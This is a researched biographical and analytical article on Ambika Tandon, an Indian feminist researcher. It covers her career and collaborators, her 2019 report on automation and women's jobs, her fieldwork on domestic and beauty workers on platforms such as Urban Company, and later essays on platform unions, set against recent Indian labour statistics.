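# Ambika Tandon: career and research on gender, technology and work in India

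## Career, posts and collaborators

Ambika Tandon is a feminist researcher and activist who studies labour and digital technology in India. Much of her published work comes from her years at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit that researches the internet and digital technologies from policy and academic perspectives. She contributes to Platypus, the research blog of the Committee for the Anthropology of Science, Technology and Computing (CASTAC). According to her latest public profile, in CASTAC's *Author Archives*, she is a PhD candidate in human geography at the University of Cambridge.

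Tandon writes in her A+ Alliance directory entry, *Ambika Tandon*, that she researches gender and technology, with a focus on women's labour and health. The alliance is a feminist coalition concerned with algorithms and inequality. Her health research includes a study of the Mother and Child Tracking System, an Indian data system for reproductive health. She has also studied the tools that the state and private companies use to monitor women. Most of this is policy research with recommendations for government and business, and she works with women-led labour unions to include their views.

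### Platform work and the caste terms

Platform work, which many writers call gig work, is paid work that people find through an app or website, or that an app or website assigns or manages. Ride-hailing and food delivery are the most familiar kinds, but it also includes cleaning, childcare, home repair and beauty services. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, defines it more narrowly as the matching of supply and demand for paid work by an algorithm on an online platform. In their introduction to *The Formalization of Social Precarities*, an anthology on India, Brazil and Bangladesh by Tandon, Rathi and colleagues (2024), Aiha Nguyen and Murali Shanmugavelan accept this definition as accurate but object that it leaves out the employment relationship. Platform companies set rules that restrict customers and, more often, workers, even though they present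 themselves as neutral go-betweens.

Writing for a London School of Economics blog, Tandon defined digital labour platforms broadly, as digital interfaces through which people exchange goods or services. This definition suits Tandon's research better than a narrower one because it includes sites that only show domestic workers' profiles to households and leave both to agree on hours and pay.

Caste is a hereditary social ranking in South Asia, long tied to occupation. Dalits are the communities that higher castes treated as untouchable, while Bahujan, literally "the many", is a broader political name for the oppressed castes together. Adivasis are indigenous peoples, and Savarnas are those who benefit from caste privilege. These terms come up throughout Tandon's work because, as she notes, women from Dalit, Bahujan, Adivasi and low-income groups make up most of India's paid domestic and care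 workforce. Tandon and her co-author Aayush Rathi belong to dominant castes, and they say so in their essay for the 2024 anthology before discussing the discrimination that workers face.

### At the Centre for Internet and Society

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) works on labour, digital rights, freedom of expression, access to knowledge, internet governance and data rights. It began its labour research in 2018, according to its page *Platform Work*, and studies how digital systems affect informal labour, meaning work with little or no legal protection. Its labour work combines original research, some of it carried out with workers, research support for workers' movements, and engagement with the public and policymakers. This mixture helps explain the range of Tandon's output, which includes journal articles, union projects and policy recommendations.

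The funding on record was for individual projects. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of groups that work on internet rights, supported the CIS study of domestic work on platforms as part of its Feminist Internet Research Network. The same network and the Internet Society Foundation supported the 2022 Internet Researchers' Conference, an event that CIS started in 2016 through a programme called researchers@work.

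Tandon was at CIS by 2019. Between June and November that year, she and her colleagues conducted 60 in-depth interviews in New Delhi and Bengaluru for the domestic work study. CIS also published a report on automation and women's jobs that year, the earliest of her main publications. On 1 September, the feminist technology site GenderIT published her article "Doing standpoint theory", about research with domestic workers and their unions. Standpoint theory is the feminist view that research should start from the lived experience of marginalised people.

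GenderIT's author page, *Ambika Tandon*, gives her title at this stage as "researcher" and lists two further articles. One, from April 2020, introduces reflections by four researchers who had interviewed workers for the domestic work project. The other, from February 2021, came out of a separate CIS project on helplines for survivors of gender-based violence during the COVID-19 pandemic. Women without access to a phone, email or social media were the most likely to get no help from these helplines.

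The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) gives her a different title, Senior Policy Officer, on its undated author page, *Ambika Tandon*. It describes her work as gender-based research across projects on the future of work, privacy and feminist research methods. The page also lists recent items she posted to the CIS website, dated from November 2019 to May 2022. They include a project with City University on gender, health communications and online activism, a January 2020 call for researchers on welfare, gender and surveillance, and the agenda for a consultation in April 2020. Some are administrative notices, so the list is a better guide to her duties than to her writing.

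By May 2022 she was a senior researcher in charge of programmes, according to the programme of the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Researchers' Conference* (2022), where her responsibilities are gender, labour in the digital economy, and the effects of emerging technologies on social inequality. She has the same title on the London School of Economics blog. The dates do not establish that she rose from researcher to policy officer to senior researcher, because the newest item on the "Senior Policy Officer" page is from the same month as the conference. Either the two titles overlapped or CIS had left an old biography in place.

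The dates when Tandon joined and left CIS are not on public record. According to *Ambika Tandon*, a profile by the American research institute Data & Society, she has six years' experience in civil society organisations working on development and digital rights. This is only a clue to when she joined CIS, because the six years cover all her civil society work and the profile is undated. None of her profiles lists a degree before the PhD.

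### AWID, Data & Society and Cambridge

Tandon has also worked for the Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID), an international feminist organisation. She was its Building Feminist Economies Initiative Lead, according to her contributor page on Global Voices, an international news and blogging site. In that role she worked to build collaboration between labour and feminist movements, which was similar to her work with domestic workers' unions at CIS. The page does not date the post, but she may well have held it between CIS and Cambridge, since she was still at CIS in May 2022 and CASTAC now lists AWID among her past employers.

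Data & Society, an independent non-profit institute that studies data-centred technology, called Tandon an affiliate in an older version of its profile of her. It is unclear what the affiliation involved beyond writing. She and Rathi wrote the essay on India for the institute's April 2024 anthology, after fieldwork in New Delhi between March and May 2023. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation supported the anthology, and the technology news site Rest of World covered it the same month.

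Data & Society describes Tandon as a PhD student at Cambridge studying outcomes for women workers in India's platform economy. Her CASTAC profile lists her discipline as human geography. Neither profile gives her start date, supervisor or thesis title.

Tandon co-wrote *Writing About/With Platform Unions*, a three-part essay on CASTAC's blog about Bengaluru, Kolkata and Delhi. The writer of the Delhi part describes a year of fieldwork among delivery workers and a decision, after seeing several strikes up close, to join a labour union as an organiser while continuing the research. That part is unsigned, but Tandon probably wrote it, because she was also the member of the group who interviewed a Delhi union organiser for a later post in the same series. If so, she has finished the main fieldwork for her doctoral thesis. Nothing in her CASTAC profile suggests that she had completed the degree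 by August 2026, when the series ended.

### Collaborators

Tandon rarely publishes alone. Her most frequent co-author is Aayush Rathi, a research lead at CIS with a degree in law and humanities from India's National University of Juridical Sciences. According to Data & Society's *Aayush Rathi*, he works on informal labour, welfare systems and digitisation, and helps raise funds for Tails, a free operating system. He and Tandon wrote the 2021 CIS report on domestic work, *Platforms, Power, and Politics*, and the 2024 essay on apps that control entry to housing complexes.

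Tandon and Rathi also wrote *Sustaining urban labour markets* (2024), a journal article on migrants who find domestic work in cities. It compares digital platforms with placement agencies, the traditional intermediaries that recruit domestic workers and place them with households. The article uses qualitative material from workers in Delhi and Bengaluru and from platforms, unions and government agencies. The 2019 interviews covered the same cities and kinds of informant, so the article and the CIS report very likely draw on the same fieldwork. If so, they are not independent sources of evidence on domestic work.

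Tandon's work with Abhishek Sekharan focuses more on women who work through on-demand apps, which assign short tasks and set the pay and terms. Sekharan studied applied economics and urban studies, and at CIS he worked on a digital labour project about the spread of platforms and its consequences for workers' rights. In 2021, he and Tandon wrote an article for the Indian news site Scroll.in on start-ups and their women workers. In their 2022 journal article, *Labouring (on) the app*, they examine how women share information, cope with opaque algorithms and organise.

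Chiara Furtado, also at CIS, joined the two of them for a chapter on collective bargaining among beauty workers in India. It appeared in 2022 in *Global perspectives on women, work, and digital labour platforms*, by Blanchard, Hunt and colleagues, a collection of ten articles by 26 authors from the Spanish programme Digital Future Society. Most of the contributors belonged to the Gender and Gig Economy Working Group, which met online monthly and had grown to 64 members in 16 countries. Studies of platform work had concentrated on driving and delivery, where most workers are men, and the collection was a response to there being much less research on domestic work, home care and beauty services.

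All four CIS colleagues were on the eight-person team that organised the 2022 conference, which was on the theme of the home and was held online for the first time. Sumandro Chattapadhyay contributed to the planning. He and Elonnai Hickok edited CIS research.

Since Cambridge, Tandon has also worked with researchers elsewhere and with workers themselves. Bhallamudi and Gupta put together the Platypus series on platform unions, which members of the Labor Tech Research Network wrote. Tandon's co-authors included Debopriya Shome, Eesha Kunduri, Kaveri Medappa, Malcolm Katrak and three worker-organisers, Manju Goel, Abdul Nayeem and Javed Siddiqui.

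For the last post, CASTAC's *Platform Workers' Organizing Diaries* (2026), Tandon talked in Hindi with Siddiqui, a delivery and ride-hailing worker who belongs to the Rajdhani App Worker Union in Delhi. The researchers turned each organiser's answers into a short essay in English, had the whole post translated into Hindi, Kannada and Telugu, and asked the three organisers for feedback and approval before publishing it. Tandon and Siddiqui did the Hindi translation together. According to the acknowledgements, a fundraiser paid the organisers for their time. Tandon had worked similarly with organisers in the earlier CIS study of domestic work, where members of the Domestic Workers' Rights Union in Bengaluru were co-researchers.

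### Main publications

The 2019 report on automation draws on existing literature. From 2021 the main publications rest largely on fieldwork.

| Date | Title | Authors | Publisher | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | *Platforms, Power, and Politics* | Rathi and Tandon | CIS | 60 in-depth interviews, 2019 |
| 2022 | *Labouring (on) the app* | Tandon and Sekharan | *Gender & Development* | Interviews with women platform workers |
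| 2022 | "Gender and collective bargaining in the platform economy" | Sekharan, Furtado and Tandon | Digital Future Society, in Blanchard and colleagues | Primary data on beauty workers |
| 2024 | *Sustaining urban labour markets* | Tandon and Rathi | *Environment and Planning A* | Qualitative material from workers, platforms, unions and government |
| April 2024 | "The Platform Economy's Gatekeeping of Class and Caste Dominance in Urban India" | Tandon and Rathi, in Tandon and colleagues | Data & Society | Visits to four Delhi housing complexes, interviews, company documents |
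| August 2026 | *Platform Workers' Organizing Diaries* | Siddiqui, Goel, Nayeem, Bhallamudi, Gupta, Kunduri and Tandon | Platypus, the blog of CASTAC | Conversations with three union organisers |

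## The 2019 report on automation and women's jobs

Tandon and Rathi (2019), in *A Gendered 'Future of Work'*, used only existing research and official statistics to consider how automation might affect women's jobs in India. They considered two ways jobs could be lost. Machines could take over tasks in Indian factories and offices, or foreign companies could move production back home because machines had made cheap Indian labour less of an advantage. They expected clothing and electronics, which employ many women, to be among the first industries to lose work because production moved abroad.

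The report began as a working paper, *A Gendered Future of Work*, which made much the same argument. Tandon and Rathi posted it on the CIS website on 19 December 2018, so Tandon was already writing for CIS that year. The Tides Foundation, an American charity, supported the February 2019 version. Some figures changed between the two versions. The working paper puts the average gender wage gap at 39.5%, from an official survey published in 2012, while the later report gives 34%, from the International Labour Organization.

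### Which jobs go first

The framework comes from a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They divide jobs into tasks and classify each task as manual or cognitive, and as routine if it follows set steps. Technology tends to replace routine tasks and make people with cognitive skills more productive.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Factory assembly and painting: machines can take over | Domestic work, healthcare, security: hard to automate |
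| **Cognitive** | Call-centre and back-office work: software can take over | Managerial and technical work: digital tools help the worker |

Tandon and Rathi set out two rival predictions, one of which is that low-skilled, routine work will be automated first. In India, this would put factory workers at more risk than workers in services such as call centres and domestic work. Tandon and Rathi doubt this holds where labour is cheap, since a machine may cost more than the workers it replaces. During the Green Revolution, when India took up high-yield farming, farmers mechanised some manual tasks largely because cheap, locally made machines were easy to get.

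The other prediction, "ICT-based polarisation", is that middle-skilled office work disappears first. Demand then grows for highly skilled staff, while the lowest-paid manual jobs hardly change. This would put women in call centres and outsourced office work at risk, but not domestic workers. Because 135 million of India's 148 million working women had informal jobs, women as a group would lose less than men at first. They would fall behind later, as new jobs went to people with digital skills. Women made up only 29% of India's internet users at the time.

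These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because "low-skilled" covers both repetitive work, such as assembling circuit boards, and non-repetitive work, such as looking after a child. The 2018 paper, unlike the 2019 version, also lists routine manual tasks among those at risk under polarisation. On that reading, women's assembly-line jobs are at risk under both predictions.

### Skill and segregation

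Tandon and Rathi begin their own argument with the word "skill", which they regard as partly a social label. Drawing on the sociologist Veronica Beechey, they say it can mean real competence, control over how one's work is planned and done, or the status of an occupation. A job's status can have little to do with how hard it is. Midwifery, for example, takes great skill but ranks low in India because "lower" castes traditionally practised it. When women entered clerical work in the United States, employers split it into managerial tasks and badly paid ones, and gave women mostly the latter.

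Employers and governments use such labels to decide who gets training and better jobs. A woman with no certificate for her skills may look unqualified for the work that replaces hers after automation, even if she could learn it quickly.

The report's other main claim is that occupational segregation, the concentration of groups in certain jobs or ranks, will decide who loses from automation. Women are scarce in senior posts and in whole fields of work, and their work also differs by caste. Women from disadvantaged castes and Adivasi communities are more likely to work than upper-caste Hindu women, but often out of distress and in insecure, badly paid jobs. Upper-caste women hold more of the regular salaried posts.

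In its discussion of segregation, the 2019 report puts only 11% of women workers in agriculture in 2011–12, with 29% in manufacturing and 55% in services. These figures need correcting because they almost certainly cover only urban women. Agriculture still employed 43.0% of all Indian workers in 2025, according to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026). The report's argument therefore fits towns much better than villages.

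Tandon and Rathi cite a World Economic Forum prediction that men and women worldwide would lose about the same number of jobs. Because fewer women than men have jobs, equal losses would eliminate a larger share of women's jobs. In a hypothetical workforce of 75 men and 25 women, if each group lost five jobs, men would lose 6.7% of their jobs and women would lose 20%. Women's share of the workforce would fall from 25% to 22.2%. If losses were instead proportional to employment, women's share would stay the same.

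### The electronics industry

Electronics manufacturing is the report's one detailed case. Tandon and Rathi chose it because it made up 1.2% of India's GDP and employed relatively many women for a manufacturing industry. Factories preferred young, single women, who had fewer care duties and would accept contract work at low wages. Tandon and Rathi report that 46% of the women belonged to Scheduled Tribes, the official category for Adivasis, while 56% of the men came from higher social groups.

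The industry is a good example of how skill can be a label rather than a measure of ability. Managers hired women for their accuracy, dexterity and concentration, but treated these as natural female traits and paid nothing extra for them. In earlier fieldwork in north Indian factories, researcher Amrita Chhachhi had found that a worker's official skill level matched neither her education nor her experience. Some highly educated women held the same grade as women who could not read.

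Of the women in the sector, 44.3% had "unskilled" or "semi-skilled" jobs, mostly at entry level. Men outnumbered women by more than three to one in the top occupations and by more than two to one in mid-level ones. These ratios are weaker evidence of segregation than they seem, because Tandon and Rathi do not give women's share of the whole industry. If men outnumbered women by three to one overall, the same ratio in the top occupations would not show segregation.

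The link to automation is indirect. Manufacturers in general were expected to automate tasks such as painting and manual assembly, and women did much of this work in electronics. Tandon and Rathi infer that these women could lose their jobs, or could keep them but drop to a lower grade as employers placed more value on the technical skills of new recruits. Few of the women belonged to unions that might resist. Tandon and Rathi acknowledge that they had no data on how far Indian electronics factories had automated, so the case shows only which workers would be at risk.

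### Platforms and policy

Tandon and Rathi expected platforms to create jobs for women but also to reproduce existing inequalities in those jobs. Flexible hours could help women with children, but could also leave women doing paid work on top of housework while men's share of housework stayed the same. Hiding workers' identities could reduce bias in hiring, but many sites for manual work let customers choose workers by personal characteristics. Some kinds of platform work had barely opened to women, and the report cites a count of eight women driving for Uber in India. Tandon later tested these expectations in interviews with platform workers.

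Their proposals are mostly about working conditions. They wanted social security that does not depend on a long-term job, affordable childcare, official recognition of skills that women already have, and support for unions and women's self-help groups. They were cautious about benefits that employers have to pay for. India had extended paid maternity leave from 12 to 26 weeks in 2017, and they expected this to discourage small firms from hiring women at first but help keep women in work later.

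The final report leaves out the 2018 paper's recommendations for women-only science and technology colleges, better training centres and a law against online violence. The narrower list suits the report's argument better, because more training does little for women whose existing skills employers refuse to recognise.

Tandon and Rathi acknowledged that the main weakness of their work was the lack of research on how automation was affecting Indian women. They wrote that both predictions remained theoretical. Two years later, in *Automation, AI and the Future of Work in India*, Hammer and Karmakar (2021) still called the subject under-researched.

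### Women's participation since the report

Tandon and Rathi treated the decline in women's labour force participation as a reason for urgency. The share of women who had a job or were looking for one fell from 25.9% in 2011–12 to 23.7% in 2015–16, according to the figures they cited. The 2019 report credits these figures to a 2010 paper, which cannot be right because both are for later years. The working paper credits the 2015–16 figure to India's Labour Bureau, so the two figures may come from different surveys.

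The trend soon reversed. Women's participation rose from 23.3% in 2017–18 to 41.7% in 2023–24, according to the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *Significant Increase in Women Participation in Workforce* (2024). The National Statistics Office estimates it at 40.0% for 2025, with 45.9% in rural areas and 27.7% in urban areas, but warns against strict comparison with earlier years because it changed the survey's sample.

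| Period | Women's participation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 25.9% | Cited by Tandon and Rathi, survey unclear |
| 2015–16 | 23.7% | Labour Bureau survey |
| 2017–18 | 23.3% | Official annual survey |
| 2020–21 | 32.5% | Official annual survey |
| 2023–24 | 41.7% | Official annual survey |
| 2025 | 40.0% | Official annual survey, new sample |
| October 2026 | 35.0% | Official monthly survey |

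The October 2026 figure, from IANS's *India registers improvement in employment in Oct, rural areas lead* (2026), does not show that participation has dropped by five points, because the monthly and annual figures measure different things. Monthly figures are based on the past seven days, while the annual figure covers a whole year and includes people who did as little as 30 days' work on the side. A woman who works only at harvest time can count in the annual figure and be missing from most of the monthly ones. The monthly rate also varies. It was 34.2% in October 2025 and, according to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Monthly Bulletin, April, 2026* (2026), 33.9% in April 2026.

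The report's account of falling participation is therefore out of date, but its concern about the quality of women's work still applies. *Illusory or real*, from Ashoka University's economic data centre (CEDA), attributes part of the early rise in participation to a change in measurement and the sustained increase to self-employment. CEDA's *Too good to be true* adds that earnings and regular waged work had not risen with participation up to 2023–24. In 2025, the share of women workers in regular waged or salaried jobs rose from 16.6% to 18.2%, but 64.2% were still self-employed, earning on average ₹6,374 a month against ₹17,914 for self-employed men. Women's shorter hours explain part of that gap.

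Childcare remains as important as Tandon and Rathi thought. In 2025, 44.4% of women outside the labour force gave childcare or homemaking as their main reason. Women had almost caught up with men in higher education, but only 18% of women aged 20 to 29 were in paid work, against nearly 79% of men, according to a white paper covered in ANI's *Only 18% of young women in India in paid work* (2026).

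### Recent evidence on automation

The most direct new evidence comes from a study of construction in Ahmedabad by Geeta Thatra and Saloni Mundra for the labour organisations Aajeevika Bureau and Work Fair and Free, with fieldwork from December 2023 to February 2025. According to Counterview's *Automation cuts women's jobs by 80% in Ahmedabad construction industry*, they found that methods such as precast concrete and lighter blocks cut the use of low-skilled female labour by up to 80%. That figure is the largest fall under particular techniques, but both the Counterview headline and HRKatha (2025) misreport it as the share of women in the industry who lost their jobs.

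Even so, the study supports much of the 2019 argument. Machines displaced women from carrying materials, plastering and mixing concrete, and men got the new jobs operating the machines. In one large precast factory, hundreds of single male migrants did the production work, while women only cleaned. Contractors often hired married couples as a unit, which made it harder for a woman to be seen as a worker in her own right. These women lost work even though their labour was cheap, contrary to what the objection about the cost of machines would suggest.

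Kamdar (2025), in *Rains, recession, automation lead to job drought at Ahmedabad's labour nakas*, an article for The Migration Story, links the loss of work in the city to a two-year slump in construction and delays to public projects, as well as to automation. The slump and delays affect how many days' work there is for everyone, so they do not explain why women were shut out of the machine jobs.

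The evidence for office work is more speculative. Kumar and Narayanan, in *AI and the Future of Work in India*, consider low-value service jobs the most vulnerable to AI, which fits the prediction that routine office work will be automated first. They assess risk and do not count women who have lost jobs. AI has also created work, such as labelling the data used to train it. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes educated women who take these jobs for the flexibility but earn little because contractors compete on labour costs. Mohla, Bagh and Guha (2024) argue more broadly that the AI industry is spreading platform work and making women's jobs less secure, but their position paper contains no measurements of its own.

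### Tandon's statements on AI

Tandon has written little directly about AI. Her clearest statement on it is a short essay for the Organization for Ethical Source, a non-profit for technologists, which the Centre for Internet and Society lists under 7 December 2021. In a paragraph that appears in Ethical Source's original, *AI in the Future of Work*, but not in the copy on the Centre's website, Tandon discusses both the fear that women will lose office jobs and the hope that machines will open factory jobs to women by removing the need for physical strength. The Ahmedabad study gives little support to that hope, at least in construction.

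Most of the essay is about discrimination. Tandon's example is an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked down women because the company had trained it on ten years of its own hiring data. She argues that such systems apply existing biases systematically. Marketplace platforms, where customers choose whom to hire from workers' profiles, can make this worse by offering filters for religion and, in one case, caste. She also expects customer ratings to reflect prejudice, but notes that companies do not release the data that would show how much.

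She thinks technical fixes, such as removing biased associations from a model, are not enough. The law also offers limited protection because in India, as in most countries, rules against discrimination at work cover employees but not the self-employed. She calls for more diverse design teams, independent audits, and holding companies and governments accountable for faulty systems.

With Mohandas and Basu, Tandon also wrote *Comments on the Working Document*, a response to a 2020 draft on responsible AI by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. They repeat the 2019 report's point that women face a greater proportional risk of losing work to automation, and ask for training that takes caste, income and location into account. They also want the government to consider a moratorium on state uses of AI, including in policing and the courts, where the potential for harm is high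 and nobody can yet predict the effects. Neither the 2019 report nor the 2020 response discusses the risk of losing control of advanced AI systems.

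## Interviews with domestic workers, beauty workers and unions

Tandon's largest fieldwork project at CIS was *Platforms, Power, & Politics*, a 2021 report on domestic work that she wrote with Rathi. They examined how websites and apps affect how domestic workers find jobs, what they earn and how much control they have. They found that platform pay matched or slightly exceeded pay elsewhere, but that few companies offered the protections of formal employment.

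In 2019 the team carried out 65 interviews, 32 in Delhi and 33 in Bengaluru, and held two focus groups in Delhi. They interviewed 29 workers who had registered on a platform, 12 who had not, 17 companies, four unions and three government respondents. Some of the registered workers had never found work through a platform.

The appendix describes only 32 of the 41 workers, 22 women and 10 men. The nine missing workers were all in Bengaluru.

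### How the team found and interviewed workers

The study follows standpoint theory. Its supporters argue that everyone sees the world from some social position, so research that claims to be neutral often adopts the view of dominant groups. *Platforms, Power, and Politics*, the Centre for Internet and Society's page about the project, explains that the team therefore gave workers' experiences more weight than companies' accounts when the two conflicted.

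Rathi and Tandon did the Delhi interviews. In Bengaluru, organisers from the Domestic Workers' Rights Union (DWRU) received basic training and then interviewed the workers. They had not done formal research before, but they knew what to ask. One organiser, Radha, advised against asking directly about caste discrimination and suggested asking whether employers gave workers separate utensils or made them use a different lift.

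Workers' accounts are a reasonable place to start, but some may be wrong. One worker said his company gave friends different training times to stop them complaining together. He could know the timetable, but not the company's motive.

Finding platform workers was difficult. DWRU located some in Bengaluru, but the Delhi unions had not heard of the platforms. Companies introduced others, and only two companies asked the workers' permission before sharing their details. The worker's own manager often made the introduction, which may have discouraged criticism. Workers who came through a union may have been more critical than average. Rathi and Tandon do not say how many workers came by each route, so readers cannot judge the overall effect.

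The researchers also paid for access to workers' profiles and hired two people through on-demand apps for one-off cleaning. They invited both to take part only after the work was finished and paid for. Rathi and Tandon still considered it "disingenuous" to approach workers as customers.

They also acknowledge that they wrote the final report themselves, as high-income members of dominant castes, and that this affected how workers' voices come across. The Centre for Internet and Society's press release, *Platforms, Power, & Politics*, calls the report a joint work with DWRU, although only the research was done jointly.

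### Types of platform

Rathi and Tandon identify three types of platform: on-demand apps, marketplaces that work as job boards, and digital placement agencies. These agencies select a worker for a household and often negotiate the terms, much like traditional agencies.

| | Marketplace | Digital placement agency | On-demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Helper4u | Homedruid | Urban Company |
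| **Work** | Short jobs or regular posts | Regular posts | Short cleaning jobs |
| **Pay** | Worker states a wage | Company sets it near the market rate | Company sets it |
| **Company's income** | ₹100–500 from the household | ₹5,000–10,000 from the household, once or monthly | Commission, typically 20–30% or more |
| **Role after hiring** | Usually none | Managers handle problems | App monitors each job |

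Women do most domestic cleaning in India, but the on-demand cleaners were almost all men. The apps required workers to use a smartphone constantly and travel across the city at all hours, and male relatives often controlled women's phones. One manager said his company hired no women cleaners because it could not guarantee their safety. Companies also sold "deep cleaning", with machines and chemicals, as specialised work, and some of the men who did it insisted that they were not domestic workers.

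One passage in the report describes the on-demand workers as "all men", but the appendix lists 11 on-demand workers and only 10 men, so at least one must have been a woman. She was probably from CrewOnJobs, the only on-demand company in the study that took on women as cleaners.

### Pay and costs

On-demand workers earned more per hour than other domestic workers. But the on-demand workers in this comparison were men doing deep cleaning, and the others were women doing everyday housework, so it does not show that the apps would pay the same person more.

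Their real earnings were also well below the advertised figure, which seems to have been about ₹30,000 a month. That figure left out the cost of travel, equipment and unpaid training. Some companies took a deposit of up to ₹4,500–5,000, which Rathi and Tandon said was at least a third of most workers' monthly wages. That implies wages of ₹15,000 or less, about half the advertised amount.

Commissions ranged from 20% to 70%. This range can mislead, because the report's own comparison of platforms lists 20–30% or more as typical.

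Some workers stayed because they would lose their deposit, a third of a month's pay, unless they left on the company's terms. Rathi and Tandon call this a new form of bonded labour. That description is too strong, since the workers could leave if they gave up the money, but the loss was a serious deterrent.

The main problem for women on marketplaces was finding any work. One woman in Bengaluru received a single offer in six months, and the job was in Mumbai. Every company said it had more workers than jobs. This surplus gave customers more choice and helped companies keep wages low. Workers also paid their own fares to interviews, which often didn't lead to a job.

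### Ratings, filters and surveillance

Customers rated workers, but workers could rarely rate customers. On-demand workers risked suspension if their score fell below about 80%, or four stars out of five. Some customers used this risk to demand extra unpaid work. None of the workers knew exactly how companies calculated the scores, and some on marketplaces did not know they had a score.

Most marketplaces and digital placement agencies let customers filter workers by characteristics such as gender, age, language, religion or home region. One site, Bookmyhousemaids, included caste. Managers said they were meeting customer demand, but companies could choose not to. Some left out caste and religion despite requests, and Domestic For You, founded by a former labour activist, refused to allow any such selection.

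On-demand companies monitored the work most closely. Urban Company, an app for beauty, cleaning and other home services, and its rival Housejoy tracked cleaners' locations, recorded when each task began and ended, and required photographs before and after. Urban Company also introduced facial recognition to check workers' identities. It predicted when cleaners would run out of products and called to get them to buy more, at prices workers said were above the market rate.

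The report describes a company called Taskbob that texted women's husbands about each job posting. This example comes from a 2016 newspaper article, not from the interviews.

This monitoring matters legally because control over how people work is one test of whether they are employees. Rathi and Tandon conclude that on-demand companies were employers in disguise. Their evidence is strong for companies that set the price, tasks and timing, but much weaker for marketplaces, which usually had no role after a household hired someone.

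### Migrants and placement agencies

In their 2024 journal article, Tandon and Rathi conclude that platforms do not solve the problems migrant domestic workers already face, because the history of placement agencies and working arrangements in the sector still shapes the workers' position.

According to the 2021 report, traditional agencies often recruit women in villages and bring them to unfamiliar cities, which leaves them dependent on the agent. Digital agencies mostly place people who are already in the city looking for work. They avoid the most dangerous part of the process but do nothing for the women whom traditional agencies still recruit from villages.

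Seema, a cook and cleaner who had moved from Assam to Bengaluru two decades earlier, had dealt with both placement agencies and a platform. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, the agencies had withheld her wages, held her in bonded labour and taken her identity documents. The platform had done nothing illegal, but it had not found her a job. Zeenathunnisa, the DWRU organiser who interviewed her with Tandon, later helped her get new documents.

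The article's evidence is qualitative, so it can show how migrants come to depend on agents, but not how common abuse is or how much platforms reduce it.

### Beauty workers' protests

The 2021 report found that isolation made it almost impossible for platform workers to organise on their own. Only workers on Urban Company, Homedruid and Rozgar Khoj had got to know others on the same platform. Four months after the report came out, women beauty workers at Urban Company protested outside its head office in Gurugram, near Delhi.

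Sekharan, Furtado and Tandon interviewed workers and union representatives for their chapter in the collection by Blanchard and colleagues. They found that the company had sorted beauty workers into five categories by rating and offered less work to those in the lower categories. Each group had different problems, which made it harder for workers to agree on demands. The company required workers with low ratings to retrain for more than three days, up to eight hours a day, and blocked their accounts during that time.

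Women used online groups to check pay rates, share grievances and find help in emergencies. After the first protest, the All India Gig Workers' Union helped them draw up demands. More than 50 workers held another sit-in that December. Urban Company asked a court to stop the protests, calling them "a criminal conspiracy".

The chapter treats Urban Company's reaction as a sign of the workers' influence. But it reports about 100 protesters, when the company had more than 10,000 women on its platform. The company may equally have gone to court because it saw no need to negotiate.

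In *Labouring (on) the app*, Tandon and Sekharan use beauty workers' protests as a case study. They argue that algorithms do not fully organise the work, so women fill the gaps by sharing information. They say this leads the women to see themselves as workers with common interests, which makes collective action possible. This is plausible, but a study of women who did protest cannot show how often groups that share information go on to protest, because that requires a comparison with similar groups that never protested.

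Urban Company's training probably helped too, since it brought workers together in person. Beauty workers also tended to come from middle-income families, so they were more likely than domestic workers to have their own phones.

The protests grew in July 2023, when thousands of women at Urban Company demonstrated in about half a dozen cities over ratings and blocked accounts. The Japan Times (2023) called it the first nationwide action by women gig workers in India. The company replied that it had asked only "a few partners who were not meeting standards" to leave, according to Context's *India's women gig workers organise with WhatsApp, secret meetings*.

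Costs remained a grievance. The Third Eye's *New Digital Terrains, New Struggles* describes a Bengaluru beautician who paid ₹45,000 for training when she joined and later had to pay ₹13,000 for a portable bed and more training.

### The case for platforms

Supporters argue that platforms help women into paid work by letting them choose their hours. A 2023 column in Business Standard makes this case, and WageIndicator's *Urban Company Protests* credits Urban Company with structured training, higher earning potential and a safer working environment.

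In a 2021 article that the Centre for Internet and Society also posted, Sekharan and Tandon write that for workers "flexibility" is the freedom to decide when and how much to work, while for companies it can mean keeping costs low.

Urban Company's "auto-assign" feature took away flexibility that had drawn many beauty workers to the platform. They had been able to pick their jobs and hours, but under the new system they marked when they were free and the app assigned the jobs. Hundreds of women protested against this and other policies in Hyderabad in January 2024, according to CASTAC's *Gender Dimensions of Platform Work* (2026).

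None of the domestic workers in the 2019 interviews said they had registered for flexibility. Access to work was the better reason for them to register. Experienced workers relied on relatives and neighbours to find jobs, but women new to the trade often had no such contacts. One had recently separated from her husband and needed money for her daughter's surgery. After months of asking friends, she found work through a website.

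Platforms also offered some protection. Workers and unions thought that involving a third party could help people recognise domestic work as real work. Bank payments gave workers proof of their wages, and a fixed list of tasks made it easier to refuse unpaid extras, at least where workers could reach a manager. Rathi and Tandon found no evidence that the platforms, unlike some traditional agencies, were involved in trafficking.

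The best evidence in favour of platforms is that two on-demand companies, Cleanpro and Broomberg, employed their cleaners, while other companies treated workers as self-employed. Cleanpro and Broomberg paid starting salaries of ₹12,000–14,000 a month regardless of demand, and contributed to health insurance and a provident fund, a retirement savings scheme.

### Essays on unions and research

Tandon's later writing examines unions and research itself more critically. The undated essay on Bengaluru, Delhi and Kolkata, the second in the Platypus series on platform unions, came out between 24 October 2025, the latest access date in its citations, and April 2026, when the fourth post appeared.

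The three-city CASTAC essay complicates the 2021 report's call for more collective bargaining. In Bengaluru, a drivers' union used the Kannada language and local film stars to build solidarity, but members later chased and threatened motorbike-taxi riders, whom they called outsiders. In Kolkata, workers described some party-linked unions as syndicates that demanded donations. At one meeting there, only local strongmen got to speak. The essay is mostly about drivers and delivery workers, so it does not show that domestic workers' unions have the same problems.

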